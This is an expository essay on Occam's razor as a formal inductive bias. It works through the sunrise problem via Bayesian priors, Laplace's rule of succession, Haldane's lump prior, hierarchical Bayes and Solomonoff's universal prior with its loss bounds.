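# Occam's razor as a formal bias, and what it predicts a learner will extrapolate from repeated observations

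## The sunrise example and the question it raises

Occam's razor is the principle that, when several hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, one should prefer the simplest. It is named after William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century English friar and philosopher. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives his wording as "plurality should not be posited without necessity". Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have since turned this principle into several exact rules, which they often test on a simple case, the rising of the sun.

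The sun has risen every morning on record, but logic alone does not settle whether it will rise tomorrow. In section IV of his *Enquiry*, which Luminarium reproduces, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that the idea that the sun will not rise tomorrow is no less intelligible than the idea that it will, and involves no contradiction. Anyone who expects a sunrise is therefore assuming something beyond the record.

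We can record each day as 1 if the sun rises and 0 if it does not. The record is then a run of n ones. A learner is anything that turns such a record into a prediction, whether an ideal reasoner with unlimited time, a person or a trained neural network. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one continuation over another when both fit the data. The term comes from machine learning and is not a criticism. Gordon and desJardins quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations other than consistency with the observed cases.

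A learner with no bias would learn nothing from the run. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ones and zeros over ten days. Suppose a learner thinks them all equally probable and then sees nine ones. Only two sequences fit what it has seen, one ending in 1 and the other in 0, so the tenth day is still equally likely to be either. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this result by showing that every learning method does equally well when averaged over all possible data sets. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, reject the assumption of equal weights as absurd for the real world. They ask whether anyone who has seen only black ravens all their life really thinks the next one is as likely to be white. Probably no one does, but the expectation that it will be black rests on a preference for structure that the learner held before it saw any ravens.

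### Bayes' rule

Probability theory puts numbers on such a preference. A hypothesis, in the sense that matters here, is anything that fixes a probability for every possible sequence of observations; Rathmanner and Hutter treat "hypothesis", "model" and "environment" as three words for this one concept. The prior is the probability that the learner gives a hypothesis before the data arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability that the learner gives the hypothesis afterwards, and Bayes' rule connects the three:

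posterior of H = (likelihood of the data under H × prior of H) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

The hypotheses must exclude one another, and their priors must add up to 1.

A learner has two hypotheses about the sunrise. Under "always", the sun rises every day. Under "coin", it rises each day with probability 1/2, whatever happened before. The learner gives "always" a prior of 1% and "coin" 99%. Ten sunrises in a row have likelihood 1 under "always" and 1/1,024 under "coin". Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.01 and about 0.00097, and dividing the first product by their sum gives "always" a posterior of about 91%. Ten more sunrises raise it to about 99.99%. Each sunrise doubles the odds in favour of "always", so against a rival of this kind, it takes few sunrises to overcome even a very unfavourable prior.

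### "Always" against "until day X"

Another rival to "always", besides the coin, is "until day X", under which the sun rises every day up to and including day X but not on day X+1. Both "always" and "until day X" imply with certainty that the sun rises every day up to day X, so both likelihoods are 1 for observations through that day. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both priors by the same number, and the ratio of the posteriors equals the ratio of the priors.

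Suppose X is 10,000 and the learner starts with 99% on "until day 10,000" and 1% on "always". After 10,000 sunrises, more than 27 years' worth, the odds are still 99 to 1, so the learner forecasts darkness for the next morning with 99% confidence. If the sun rises anyway, the probability of "until day 10,000" drops to zero and the probability of "always" rises from 1% to 100%.

In one sense, each sunrise is a little evidence that the sun will always rise. *Justifying Induction* considers how one more sunrise changes the probability of the statement that the sun will rise on each of the next 10,000 days. Since the statement implies the sunrise, Bayes' rule divides its old probability by the probability that the learner had given to the sunrise, which raises it unless the learner was already certain of the sunrise. But the same division applies to every hypothesis that implied the sunrise.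 The probabilities of "always" and "until day 10,000" therefore increase by the same factor, as hypotheses that the sunrise ruled out lose their probability. If there are no such hypotheses, neither probability changes.

This learner does very well if we only count errors. It forecasts 10,000 sunrises correctly, gets the next morning wrong, and is right from then on. But a single error can do any amount of harm. A farmer with this prior would see no point in sowing a crop that ripens after day 10,000, and nothing he observed before that day would have changed his mind.

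So far, the doubter has put all the doubt on a single date. A more natural doubter believes only that the run will end some day. Rathmanner and Hutter call a claim like this a partial hypothesis. It covers a set of sequences and gives the data no definite probability until we specify how the belief is divided among them. How the 99% is divided matters a great deal. Two ways of dividing it illustrate this, both with "always" at 1%.

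In an even spread, the learner gives 0.1% to each X from 1 to 990. In a thinning spread, it allows any X, however large, and weights each in proportion to 1/(X(X+1)), so half of the 99% goes to X = 1, a sixth to X = 2, a twelfth to X = 3, and so on. Each sunrise rules out the one hypothesis under which the sun would not have risen that day, and the learner divides that hypothesis's probability among all the remaining hypotheses in proportion to their current probabilities.

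| Ones so far | Even spread: share of "always" | Even spread: chance of a break tomorrow | Thinning spread: share of "always" | Thinning spread: chance of a break tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.10% | 1.0% | 49.5% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 0.11% | 50.3% | 0.49% |
| 500 | 2.0% | 0.20% | 83.5% | 0.033% |
| 990 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0.009% |

"Always" overtakes all its rivals combined once the priors of the unrefuted ones add up to less than its own. This happens on day 100 with the thinning spread and on day 982 with the even spread. It must eventually happen with any spread that gives "always" a prior above zero, because the rivals' priors have a finite total, so the part beyond day n shrinks towards zero as n grows. But there is no limit on how long this can take, because a learner can put its 99% arbitrarily far out.

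With the even spread, "always" is ten times as probable as any single rival from the first day, but for 981 days it does not outweigh the remaining rivals combined. During that time, the most probable hypothesis is a poor summary of what the learner believes. In the table's last row, after 990 sunrises, both learners put 90.9% on "always", yet their estimates of a break tomorrow differ by a factor of 991. The even spread leaves all the remaining doubt on the next morning, while the thinning spread distributes it over the whole future. The even spread also makes a break look more likely as the run gets longer, from one in a thousand at the start to one in eleven just before day 991, which is the reverse of what most people would call learning from experience.

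In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, the philosopher Kevin Kelly (2005) argues that one cannot avoid choosing a prior by giving a simple and a complex theory equal probability. Suppose the simple theory can be true in only one way and the complex theory in k ways. Each theory gets a prior probability of one half, and the complex theory's half is divided equally among its k versions. If the evidence then rules out all but the simple theory and one version of the complex theory, the simple theory is k times as probable. Kelly attributes this advantage to how the possibilities were grouped. Giving all k + 1 possibilities equal probability would be just as fair, and it would remove the advantage.

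The sunrise example shows how much a prediction can depend on which possibilities a learner treats as equally likely. Suppose each sunrise is recorded as a 1, and the run of ones either continues always or breaks after one of the first 990 days. One learner gives "always" and "a break" 50% each, dividing the second 50% equally among the 990 possible days. After 990 ones, the only remaining rival to "always" is a break after day 990, and "always" leads it by 990 to 1. Another learner gives each of the 991 possible sequences about 0.1%, so the odds are even after the same 990 ones. The first learner puts the chance of a break the next morning at about 0.1% and the second puts it at 50%, though both can claim to have started without prejudice.

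### Why the informal razor cannot settle it

Occam's razor is supposed to fill this gap. "Always" looks simpler than "until day X", so the razor gives it more weight. The razor applies when other things are equal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* cites the biologist Kent Holsinger's complaint that competing hypotheses seldom explain the facts equally well. These two meet the condition because they explain every observation up to day X equally well.

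But the informal razor does not specify what to count. Kelly lists some of what people now associate with simplicity: entities, free parameters, causes, independent principles, ad hoc hypotheses, unity, symmetry, testability, and explanatory power. These can conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, elegance (how few and how concise a theory's principles are) and parsimony (how few kinds of thing it posits) typically pull in opposite directions. For example, when astronomers posited Neptune before anyone had seen it, they added an object but kept the laws of motion simple.

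Which sunrise hypothesis is simpler also depends on what one counts. If one counts adjustable numbers, "always" is simpler, since it has none and "until day X" has X. If one counts individual events, "until day X" is simpler, since it posits finitely many sunrises rather than infinitely many. (Philosophers who use the razor mostly count kinds of thing, but some count individuals too.) Physics changes the ranking again, because a star that burned for ever would need laws quite unlike the known ones, and astronomers expect the sun to run out of fuel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity* quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that people call simple whatever their habits make easy to understand. Whether and how relative simplicity can be measured objectively is still an open problem, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in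 the Philosophy of Science*.

Even an agreed ranking of hypotheses by simplicity would not be enough to compute a forecast, because Bayes' rule also requires how much more probable the simpler hypothesis is. In the even spread, "always" is ten times as probable as each rival, yet a learner that uses this prior ends up expecting a break more and more. A forecast therefore requires both a measure of simplicity, which ranks hypotheses from simple to complex, and a second rule that turns those ranks into priors.

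### What a learner ought to expect, and what it will expect

People want such rules for two reasons, which they often confuse. They may want to know what a learner should expect after n sunrises, or to predict what a particular learner will expect. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes much the same distinction. Philosophers have classically debated why scientists should use the razor, while researchers in a complementary line of work study whether humans and other organisms do use something like it. Its example is cinema, where viewers see a series of still pictures as lasting objects that move. The conjecture is that a preference for simple interpretations is part of how vision works.

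What a learner ought to expect and what it will expect are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other. A proof that every rational learner should favour "always" would not show that a given person or network does so, and a finding that people favour it would not show that they are right. The first question calls for argument and mathematics, while the second is a question of fact about a particular learner and is surprisingly hard to answer from outside. For example, a learner that puts 99% on "until day 10,000" makes the same daily forecasts for 10,000 days as one that is certain of "always". To tell them apart during that time, one would have to ask about a day after day 10,000 or examine how they work internally.

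People who slip from what a learner ought to expect to what it will expect usually argue that, because "always" is the simplest hypothesis that fits, the learner will expect another sunrise. This follows only if the learner favours simple hypotheses, measures simplicity as the forecaster does, and favours simplicity strongly enough for "always" to outweigh all its rivals combined.

The main positions on the razor differ over where the measure of simplicity should come from, or whether there can be one. In 1921, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler laws higher prior probabilities, so that "the sun always rises" would have a positive probability rather than the zero it got from Laplace's earlier calculation from frequencies. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory, which Rathmanner and Hutter defend, gives a hypothesis more weight the shorter the computer program that produces its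 predictions. Critics who follow Nelson Goodman, the inventor of the colour word "grue", argue that simplicity depends on the language used to state the hypotheses. Kelly gives up the claim that simple hypotheses are more probable and recommends the razor because a learner that follows it changes its mind as few times as possible on the way to the truth.

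## Predicting from frequencies, and giving a law its own probability

The oldest method of calculating the probability of another sunrise treats each day as a draw with a fixed but unknown chance of a sunrise, and estimates that chance from the record without considering simplicity. In 1763 the Welsh minister Richard Price published an essay on probability by his late friend Thomas Bayes. In an appendix, Price imagined a person newly brought into the world who loses sight of the sun on his first night and has no idea whether he will see it again. Price calculated that after one return, the odds are 3 to 1 that a further return is more likely than not. After a million returns, the odds are about 2^1,000,000 to 1. He added that no finite number of returns would give certainty.

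Price's figures are about the unknown chance itself, in particular whether it exceeds one half. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable the next sunrise is. His rule of succession puts that probability at (n+1)/(n+2) after n sunrises in n days.

Let θ be the unknown chance of a sunrise, and suppose the learner starts with a uniform prior, which treats all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given θ, n sunrises in a row have probability θⁿ. The average of θⁿ over all values from 0 to 1 is 1/(n+1), so this is the probability the learner initially gives to n sunrises in a row. The probability of n+1 sunrises in a row is likewise 1/(n+2). Dividing 1/(n+2) by 1/(n+1) gives the probability of another sunrise after n in a row, which is (n+1)/(n+2).

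The same result follows without calculus. Pick θ at random between 0 and 1, then pick another number the same way for each day. The sun rises if the day's number is below θ. After n sunrises, θ is the largest of the n+1 numbers picked so far, so the sun fails to rise tomorrow only if the next number is larger than θ. Each of the n+2 numbers is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance of failure is 1/(n+2).

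In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace dated the beginning of history to 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, ago and concluded that one could bet 1,826,214 to one on a sunrise tomorrow, which makes the chance of no sunrise 1 in 1,826,215. He added that the number is incomparably greater for someone who recognises what regulates the days and seasons and sees that nothing at present can stop it. Price similarly warned that his own calculations assume total ignorance of nature, and that someone who has found nature generally regular can reasonably be much more confident, after only a few trials, that a result will repeat.

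Laplace also criticised the naturalist Buffon, who had put the chance of failure at 1 in 2ⁿ. Buffon's figure is within a factor of about two of what a learner would get by considering only "always" and a fair coin, with equal priors. Laplace's rule is far more cautious because it also allows for frequencies such as 99.9999%, which are hard to distinguish from certainty even after a very long run.

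### Why "always" stays at zero

The same averages give the probability of k more sunrises after n, which is (n+1)/(n+k+1). This approaches 1 as n grows with k fixed, but falls towards 0 as k grows with n fixed. After Laplace's 5,000 years, the chance of another 5,000 without a break is about one half, and the chance of another 50,000 is about 9%. The probability that the sun will always rise is the limit as k grows, so it is zero after a record of any length.

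The zero comes from the prior. A uniform prior spreads its probability over a continuum of values, which leaves none for the single value θ = 1, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. Laplace gave a small example in which this does not happen. An urn contains two balls, each white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. Laplace compared "one white and one black" with "both white", gave them equal prior probabilities, and got 1/5 and 4/5 after the two draws. The probability of the law that every draw is white therefore rises from 1/2 to 4/5. But if there are N balls and every number of white balls from 0 to N is equally likely at the start, "all white" has a prior probability of 1/(N+1), which shrinks to zero as N grows.

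Laplace's learner assigns probabilities to the first break almost as the doubter with the thinning spread did. That doubter gave each "until day X" a weight proportional to 1/(X(X+1)). Under the rule of succession, a run that lasts exactly X days has probability 1/((X+1)(X+2)), which is the same pattern shifted by one day. However, Laplace's learner gives "always" zero probability, whereas the doubter gave it 1%.

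Many people have found the zero unacceptable. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, quote the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who noted in 1847 that if 100 cases have all gone one way and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1000 to 101 against all the rest going the same way. De Morgan thought this contradicted all our notions, but he defended the implied probability as a minimum, which a general belief in uniform laws could raise. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys wrote that the result "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

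Assuming a finite number of cases does not help much. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad showed that if the first m of a class's N members all have some property, then under Laplace's assumptions the probability that all N have it is (m+1)/(N+1). Jeffreys complained that we could then never be reasonably sure that apple trees would always bear apples. If there were a trillion days in total, the probability that the sun rises on all of them, given the record of sunrises Laplace used, would be about two in a million.

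One could also accept the zero, as Price did. He wrote that even the most uniform experience leaves some reason against concluding that events will always go the same way. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, considers replacing "always" with a weaker claim, that θ is at least some value just below 1. After Laplace's run, the probability that θ is below 99.999% is about 1 in 85 million. But a sun that rises with a chance of 99.999% each day would fail to rise about once every 274 years, so this claim is much weaker than what people usually have in mind. Hutter calls the approach "not unreasonable" but prefers to give θ = 1 a probability of its own.

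### Half the prior on "always"

In *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) trace this repair to three papers that the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch wrote with Jeffreys between 1919 and 1923. Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed giving a general law a positive prior that does not shrink as the number of cases grows. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane turned the idea into a formula by combining a lump of probability on one value with a smooth spread over the others.

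Suppose a learner gives 1/2 to "always" and 1/2 to the free-frequency model, in which θ can be anything from 0 to 1 with a uniform prior. After n sunrises, the likelihood is 1 under "always" and 1/(n+1) under the free-frequency model. Bayes' rule then gives:

probability of "always" = (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(n+1)) = (n+1)/(n+2)

The free-frequency model has the remaining probability, 1/(n+2). The sun can fail to rise tomorrow only if this model is true, and in that case the chance of failure is Laplace's 1/(n+2). The overall chance of failure is therefore 1/(n+2)².

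The probability that the sun rises every day for ever is now the same as the probability Laplace gave to one more sunrise. With his 1,826,213 days, the chance that "always" is false is 1 in 1,826,215, and the chance of no sunrise tomorrow is about 1 in 3.3 trillion. Even after short runs, the two learners disagree about predictions far enough ahead. After ten sunrises, Laplace's rule gives eleven more in a row a probability of 1/2, while the learner with the lump gives them 23/24, or about 96%.

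The lump's exact size matters less than its existence. Haldane showed that the probability of the law tends to 1 as confirming observations accumulate, however small its prior was. A learner that gives "always" a prior probability of one in a million raises it to about 65% after Laplace's run of sunrises. If the sun then fails to rise, the probability of "always" drops to zero and, as Hutter notes, the learner makes exactly the forecasts it would have made from the uniform prior.

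The philosophers W. E. Johnson, in the 1920s, and Rudolf Carnap, by 1952, arrived at the same zero by setting conditions on forecasts instead of choosing a prior over θ. Their main condition was that the forecast for an outcome depends only on how many observations there have been and how many had that outcome. With two outcomes treated alike, this leads to a continuum of rules that give another sunrise after n in a row a probability of (n + λ/2)/(n + λ), where λ (lambda) sets how slowly the learner moves away from even odds. Laplace's rule has λ = 2. As λ approaches 0, the learner becomes almost certain after one sunrise, and as λ goes to infinity, it stops learning. But every rule with λ above zero gives "always" a probability of zero, and Carnap's critics objected to this. Wagenmakers and colleagues report that Jaakko Hintikka and others repaired the system in the 1960s and 1970s by letting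 forecasts also depend on how many kinds of outcome have appeared. "Always" then has a positive probability as long as the learner has seen only sunrises.

### The Bayesian Occam factor

The learner with the lump started by giving "always" and the free-frequency model a probability of one half each. Its preference for "always" came from the run, which multiplied the odds in favour of "always" by n+1. Statisticians call such a multiplier a Bayes factor. It is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another.

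Bayes' rule scores the free-frequency model by its average fit over all the values of θ it allows. Its best fit would practically tie with "always", because θ can be as close to 1 as one likes. Before the first day, the model gives every possible number of sunrises in n days, from 0 to n, the same probability, 1/(n+1). "Always" gives probability 1 to n sunrises, so it gains a factor of n+1 over the free-frequency model if the sun rises every day, and is refuted if it ever fails to rise. The Bayesian Occam factor is this penalty on a flexible hypothesis for spreading its probability over outcomes that did not occur.

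We can also measure the penalty in bits using log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the learner gave to what happened. "Always" gives each sunrise a probability of 1, so its loss is always zero. The free-frequency model gives the first sunrise a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit, and the second 2/3, for a loss of 0.58 bits. Its loss keeps shrinking each day after that, and the total after n days is log₂(n+1). This is 10 bits after 1,023 days and about 20.8 bits after Laplace's 1,826,213 days, or 5,000 years. Nearly half the evidence for "always" over the free-frequency model therefore comes from the first three years.

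The Occam factor does nothing against "until day 1,826,213", which fits Laplace's run exactly as well as "always" does.

### Simplicity from a hierarchy of hypotheses

The factor can still help if we treat X as an adjustable number inside a broader theory. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes*, an online essay, argues for deriving a preference for simplicity this way and credits the idea to earlier work in philosophy and machine learning. The top level of the hierarchy consists of theories about what the world fundamentally contains. Each theory includes many specific hypotheses, one for each setting of its adjustable numbers. In Ptolemaic astronomy, for example, the earth is at the centre and everything else moves in circles, but many different orbits are possible. The learner divides its prior equally among the theories, then each theory's share among its hypotheses, so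 each version of a more complicated theory gets less, as in Kelly's example.

We can apply this to the sunrise with two theories. The first is that the run never breaks, and it contains only the hypothesis "always". The second is that the run breaks some day, and it contains every hypothesis of the form "until day X". We give each theory a probability of one half and divide the second theory's half among the values of X using the thinning spread. After n sunrises, "always" is n times as probable as all the surviving "until day X" hypotheses combined, and the chance of a break tomorrow is 1/(n+1)². These figures are almost the same as those from Haldane's prior, even though neither theory involves a frequency.

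This approach is attractive because the preference for "always" follows from treating the theories evenly, so nobody has to decree that simple hypotheses are more probable or measure the length of a computer program. The essay argues that when people call a theory simple, they mean that it posits few things or uniform laws, and that the length of its statement in some language is only a stand-in for this. Program length is easier to formalise, but on this view that is a poor reason to choose it. A commenter replied that weighting programs by length also treats all long programs evenly. The essay's author answered that such evenness depends on the programming language.

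The weak point is the choice of what counts as one theory. The essay acknowledges that it is unclear whether Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomy are two theories or two versions of the theory that planets move in circles. It conjectures, without proof, that any reasonable grouping will still constrain our inferences a lot. In the sunrise example, the two learners differed only in their grouping, yet one put the chance of a break the next morning at 0.1% and the other at 50%. Treating theories evenly also doesn't tell the learner how to spread its belief over X, since it cannot give equal positive weight to infinitely many days.

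### Uniform over what?

The free-frequency model has a similar problem. Laplace started from cases he called equally possible, and Wrinch and Jeffreys suggested that he seems to have meant equally probable. But a learner that spreads its belief evenly over θ does not spread it evenly over θ¹⁰⁰⁰, the chance that the sun rises 1,000 days in a row. Someone who thinks in 1,000-day periods might consider an even spread over θ¹⁰⁰⁰ just as neutral, though it puts far more weight on values of θ near 1.

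Regrouping the outcomes has a similar effect. In Hutter's example, ravens are first classed as black or non-black, and then as black, white or coloured. A uniform prior over the three proportions is not uniform over the proportion of black ravens. For the sunrise, we could likewise record two kinds of failure, such as a late sunrise and no sunrise at all.

Jeffreys (1946), in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*, addressed the rescaling problem with a method of constructing a prior that gives the same result whichever scale one starts from. For a chance θ, the prior is proportional to 1/√(θ(1−θ)), which favours values near 0 and 1. This prior does not solve the regrouping problem. According to Hutter, the only prior in this standard family that treats outcomes alike under every grouping makes the learner certain of the next sunrise after seeing just one.

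The table shows how much this matters for Laplace's 1,826,213 sunrises. The last column assumes that half the prior is on "always" and half is on the free-frequency model, spread as each row describes.

| Spread of the free-frequency model | Bayes factor for "always" | In bits | Chance of failure tomorrow without a lump | Chance of failure tomorrow with half on "always" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over θ | 1.83 million | 20.8 | 1 in 1.83 million | 1 in 3.3 trillion |
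| Even over θ¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,827 | 10.8 | 1 in 1.83 million | 1 in 3.3 billion |
| Jeffreys's invariant prior | 2,395 | 11.2 | 1 in 3.65 million | 1 in 8.8 billion |
| Even over three outcomes | 1.67 trillion | 40.6 | 1 in 0.91 million | 1 in 1.5 quintillion |

Without a lump of prior probability on "always", the four forecasts for tomorrow are within a factor of four of one another. With one, they differ by a factor of more than 400 million, because the spread also affects how quickly "always" beats the free-frequency model. The figure of 20.8 bits therefore depends on the choice of prior. But "always" ends up with more than 99.9% of the probability in every row, so the rescaling objection weakens the exact numbers much more than the conclusion that the law wins.

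### Which laws get a lump

The forecast depends heavily on which hypotheses get a lump of prior probability. Suppose a learner puts a quarter of its prior on "always", a quarter on "until day 1,826,213" and half on the free-frequency model. After 1,826,213 sunrises, the free-frequency model has almost no probability left, and the learner gives the sun about an even chance of rising the next day. Haldane's formula avoids this only because it gives a lump to "always" and none to "until day X".

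A defender can say that giving "always" its own positive probability is more than favouritism. The free-frequency model treats any two records of the same length with the same number of sunrises as equally probable, whatever order the sunrises come in. Statisticians call such records exchangeable. The hypothesis that the sun will miss only day X+1 must then have the same probability for every X. There are infinitely many such hypotheses, so each must have probability zero, or the total would exceed 1. "Always" can have a positive probability because rearranging an endless run of sunrises changes nothing.

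But the defence assumes that no day is different from the rest, which is what someone who believes in "until day X" denies. Hutter also considers it "more than questionable" to treat sunrises as independent draws with a fixed chance. Without that assumption, it is less clear which hypothesis gets the lump of probability. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that a record with some failures in its first ten days and only successes afterwards still has a long-run frequency of exactly 1. A lump on "the long-run frequency is 1" would then have to be shared between "always" and every hypothesis with only a few exceptions.

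Sometimes knowledge of the subject determines where the lump of prior probability goes. Haldane's example was a primrose with twelve pairs of chromosomes. Two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes 11 times out of 12, and then exactly half the offspring should show a new combination of the parents' traits. If they lie on the same chromosome, the proportion can be anything from zero to a half. Haldane therefore put 11/12 of the prior on exactly one half and spread the rest below it. In Etz and Wagenmakers's worked example, 160 out of 400 seedlings show new combinations, and the probability that the genes are on different chromosomes falls from 92% to 2.8%. The biology supplies both the special value and its weight, so nobody has to judge which value is simplest. Laplace's remark about the regulator of the days suggests a similar reply for the sunrise, since astronomy gives no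 reason to single out day 1,826,214.

Without such knowledge, the learner needs a general rule for ranking laws. Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed one for laws in the form of differential equations, which describe how quantities change. They took several positive whole numbers from each equation, added them up, and held that a law with a smaller sum is simpler and more probable. According to *The stages of scientific evolution according to Dorothy Wrinch*, this Simplicity Postulate did not spread fast or last long, and working scientists do not choose between equations by adding up such numbers. It is also unclear which differential equation would express "until day X".

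Once one value of θ is treated as a special case, it is hard to stop adding others. In the second century, the Greek physician Galen distinguished things that always happen from those that usually happen, those that happen about half the time and those that rarely happen. Hutter argues that if θ = 1 deserves a lump of prior probability, so do θ = 0, 1/2 and 1/6, the last two because people consider them when they ask whether a coin or a die is fair. He therefore gives a positive prior to every value of θ that a computer program can calculate, with more for the values that need only a short program.

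## Weighting hypotheses by program length

The American researcher Ray Solomonoff based the prior probability of every sequence of observations on the lengths of the computer programs that print it. Hutter's positive prior for every chance that a program can calculate is one case of this broader theory. It drops the assumption that the days are independent draws with a fixed chance. Programs can express "the sun always rises", "the sun rises until day X" or "the sun fails every thousandth day", so the same rule gives each a positive prior. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) presented few rigorous results. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin gave the idea a rigorous mathematical basis around 1970.

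### Coin flips that write a program

A universal machine is a computer that can do anything any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. The reference machine is the universal machine chosen for measuring program length. The choice is disputed, but suppose for now that it has been made.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print the object and stop. Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the idea in the 1960s. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a typical record of a million coin flips has no program much shorter than the record itself. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) uses a variant of K in which the machine reads its program from left to right and must detect where it ends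 from the program alone, so no complete program can be the beginning of a longer one.

This condition lets us turn program lengths into prior probabilities. Suppose we feed the machine fair coin flips as its program. The chance that the first L flips match a particular L-bit program is 2^(−L). No sequence of flips can begin with two different complete programs, so these chances add up to at most 1, as prior probabilities must. We therefore measure simplicity by program length, and each extra bit halves a program's prior.

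Solomonoff's universal prior M(x) is the probability that the machine's output starts with x when its input is coin flips. As a formula:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output starts with x

The length of p counts only the flips the machine has read by the time it finishes printing x, which avoids double counting. The learner's probability of another sunrise after the record x is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x).

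A program counts towards the probability of a run of ones if its output starts with that run, even if the output continues afterwards. A program that prints exactly n ones and stops has to encode n, but a program that prints ones forever does not. The second program therefore contributes the same amount to the probability of the run, however long the run is.

The learner that thought all ten-day records equally probable, and so learned nothing, in effect assumed that coin flips generate the record directly. In Solomonoff's scheme, coin flips generate a program, which then prints the record. Hutter (2006) points out in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* that the no-free-lunch theorems also start from a uniform distribution, and that passing it through a universal machine is enough to escape their conclusion. Orderly records become much more probable than disorderly ones,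 because every sequence of flips that begins with a short program for an orderly record will print that record.

The sum also includes hypotheses that involve chance. For example, a short program that copies the remaining coin flips from its input to its output represents the hypothesis of a fair coin. More generally, M equals, up to a constant factor, the sum of all the hypotheses in a very large class, each weighted by 2^(−K). The class contains every hypothesis whose probabilities a program can calculate, which Hutter notes includes all of today's valid theories of physics.

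Solomonoff's learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the record, including very long ones. Its advocates trace this to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who advised against discarding any explanation that agrees with the evidence. The learner therefore forecasts by a weighted vote of all these hypotheses, not from the simplest one alone. The simplest has the most weight, but many longer ones can together outweigh it, as happened to "always" for 981 days under the even spread.

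### The most a mixture can lose

The main argument for M is a guarantee about its total log loss, and the proof is short. A mixture is a learner that forecasts from a weighted sum of hypotheses. Let H be any hypothesis in the mixture, with weight w.

1. The probability that the mixture gives to a record is the sum, over all its hypotheses, of each one's weight times the record's probability under it. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the single term for H, which is w times the record's probability under H. Mathematicians call this property dominance.
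2. The probability of a whole record is the product of the daily forecasts for what happened. Logarithms turn products into sums, so a learner's total log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole record.
3. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides in step 1 shows that the mixture's total loss is at most H's total loss plus −log₂ w.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives this proof for records of any length and assumes nothing about where they come from. A hypothesis with a weight of 2^(−k) can beat the mixture by at most k bits in total over all days. For a weight of one in a thousand, the limit is about 10 bits.

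Suppose that a program of k bits prints the sequence that the learner will see. The program's forecasts are always right, so it has no loss, and M loses at most k bits in total. M loses at least 1 bit on each day that it gives the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 or less, so there can be at most k such days. The probability that M fails to give to the actual outcome, added up over all days, is at most k times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69k. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the same bound with an added constant. For a sequence with a 100-bit program, the total is at most about 69 over an unlimited number of days, so the daily error must shrink towards zero.

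The hypothesis "always" needs only a very short program, and Hutter concludes that M quickly becomes confident that the sun will rise tomorrow. If the sun never failed to rise, a learner that was certain of "always" from the start would still do better. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) makes this point about a sequence of all zeros, on which a machine that only prints zeros has no loss. Solomonoff's learner always has some loss because it also gives weight to other hypotheses, but the total is finite.

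Laplace's rule has no such limit, because its loss on an unbroken run of n observations is log₂(n+1), which keeps growing. M also does well where Laplace's rule works best. Suppose the sun rises with a fixed chance that no program can calculate. M cannot contain that exact hypothesis, but Laplace's rule is a short program, so M's loss can exceed its loss by at most a constant number of bits. Hutter uses this argument to claim that M is at least as good, apart from a constant, as any mixture a program can compute, whatever the world is like.

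The loss bound supports using M even if nature is not computable, because M still does nearly as well as any method we could program. Another defence of M is that its forecasts will converge on the truth, but this assumes that nature is computable, which Sterkenburg rightly says is hard to assess.

M is also nearly the best mixture of its kind. Hutter shows that if an m-bit program can compute a rival prior, switching to that prior can improve the bound for any hypothesis by at most about m bits. The universal prior largely avoids the rescaling problem of Laplace's uniform prior. Switching from θ to θ¹⁰⁰⁰ changes the learner's weight for any particular chance by at most a constant factor, because a short program converts one number into the other.

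However, the bound limits only the total error, so M can still make a serious error tomorrow if its errors stay within that total. The total can also be too large to be informative. In an example of Hutter's, the learner repeatedly sees the same image, which takes a million bits to describe. The bound then only guarantees fewer than a million errors, although a person would expect the same image again after seeing it a few times. A sharper bound limits future errors by the information the learner still lacks after what it has already seen. After one image, this is only a small constant, because the learner is missing only the rule "the same again".

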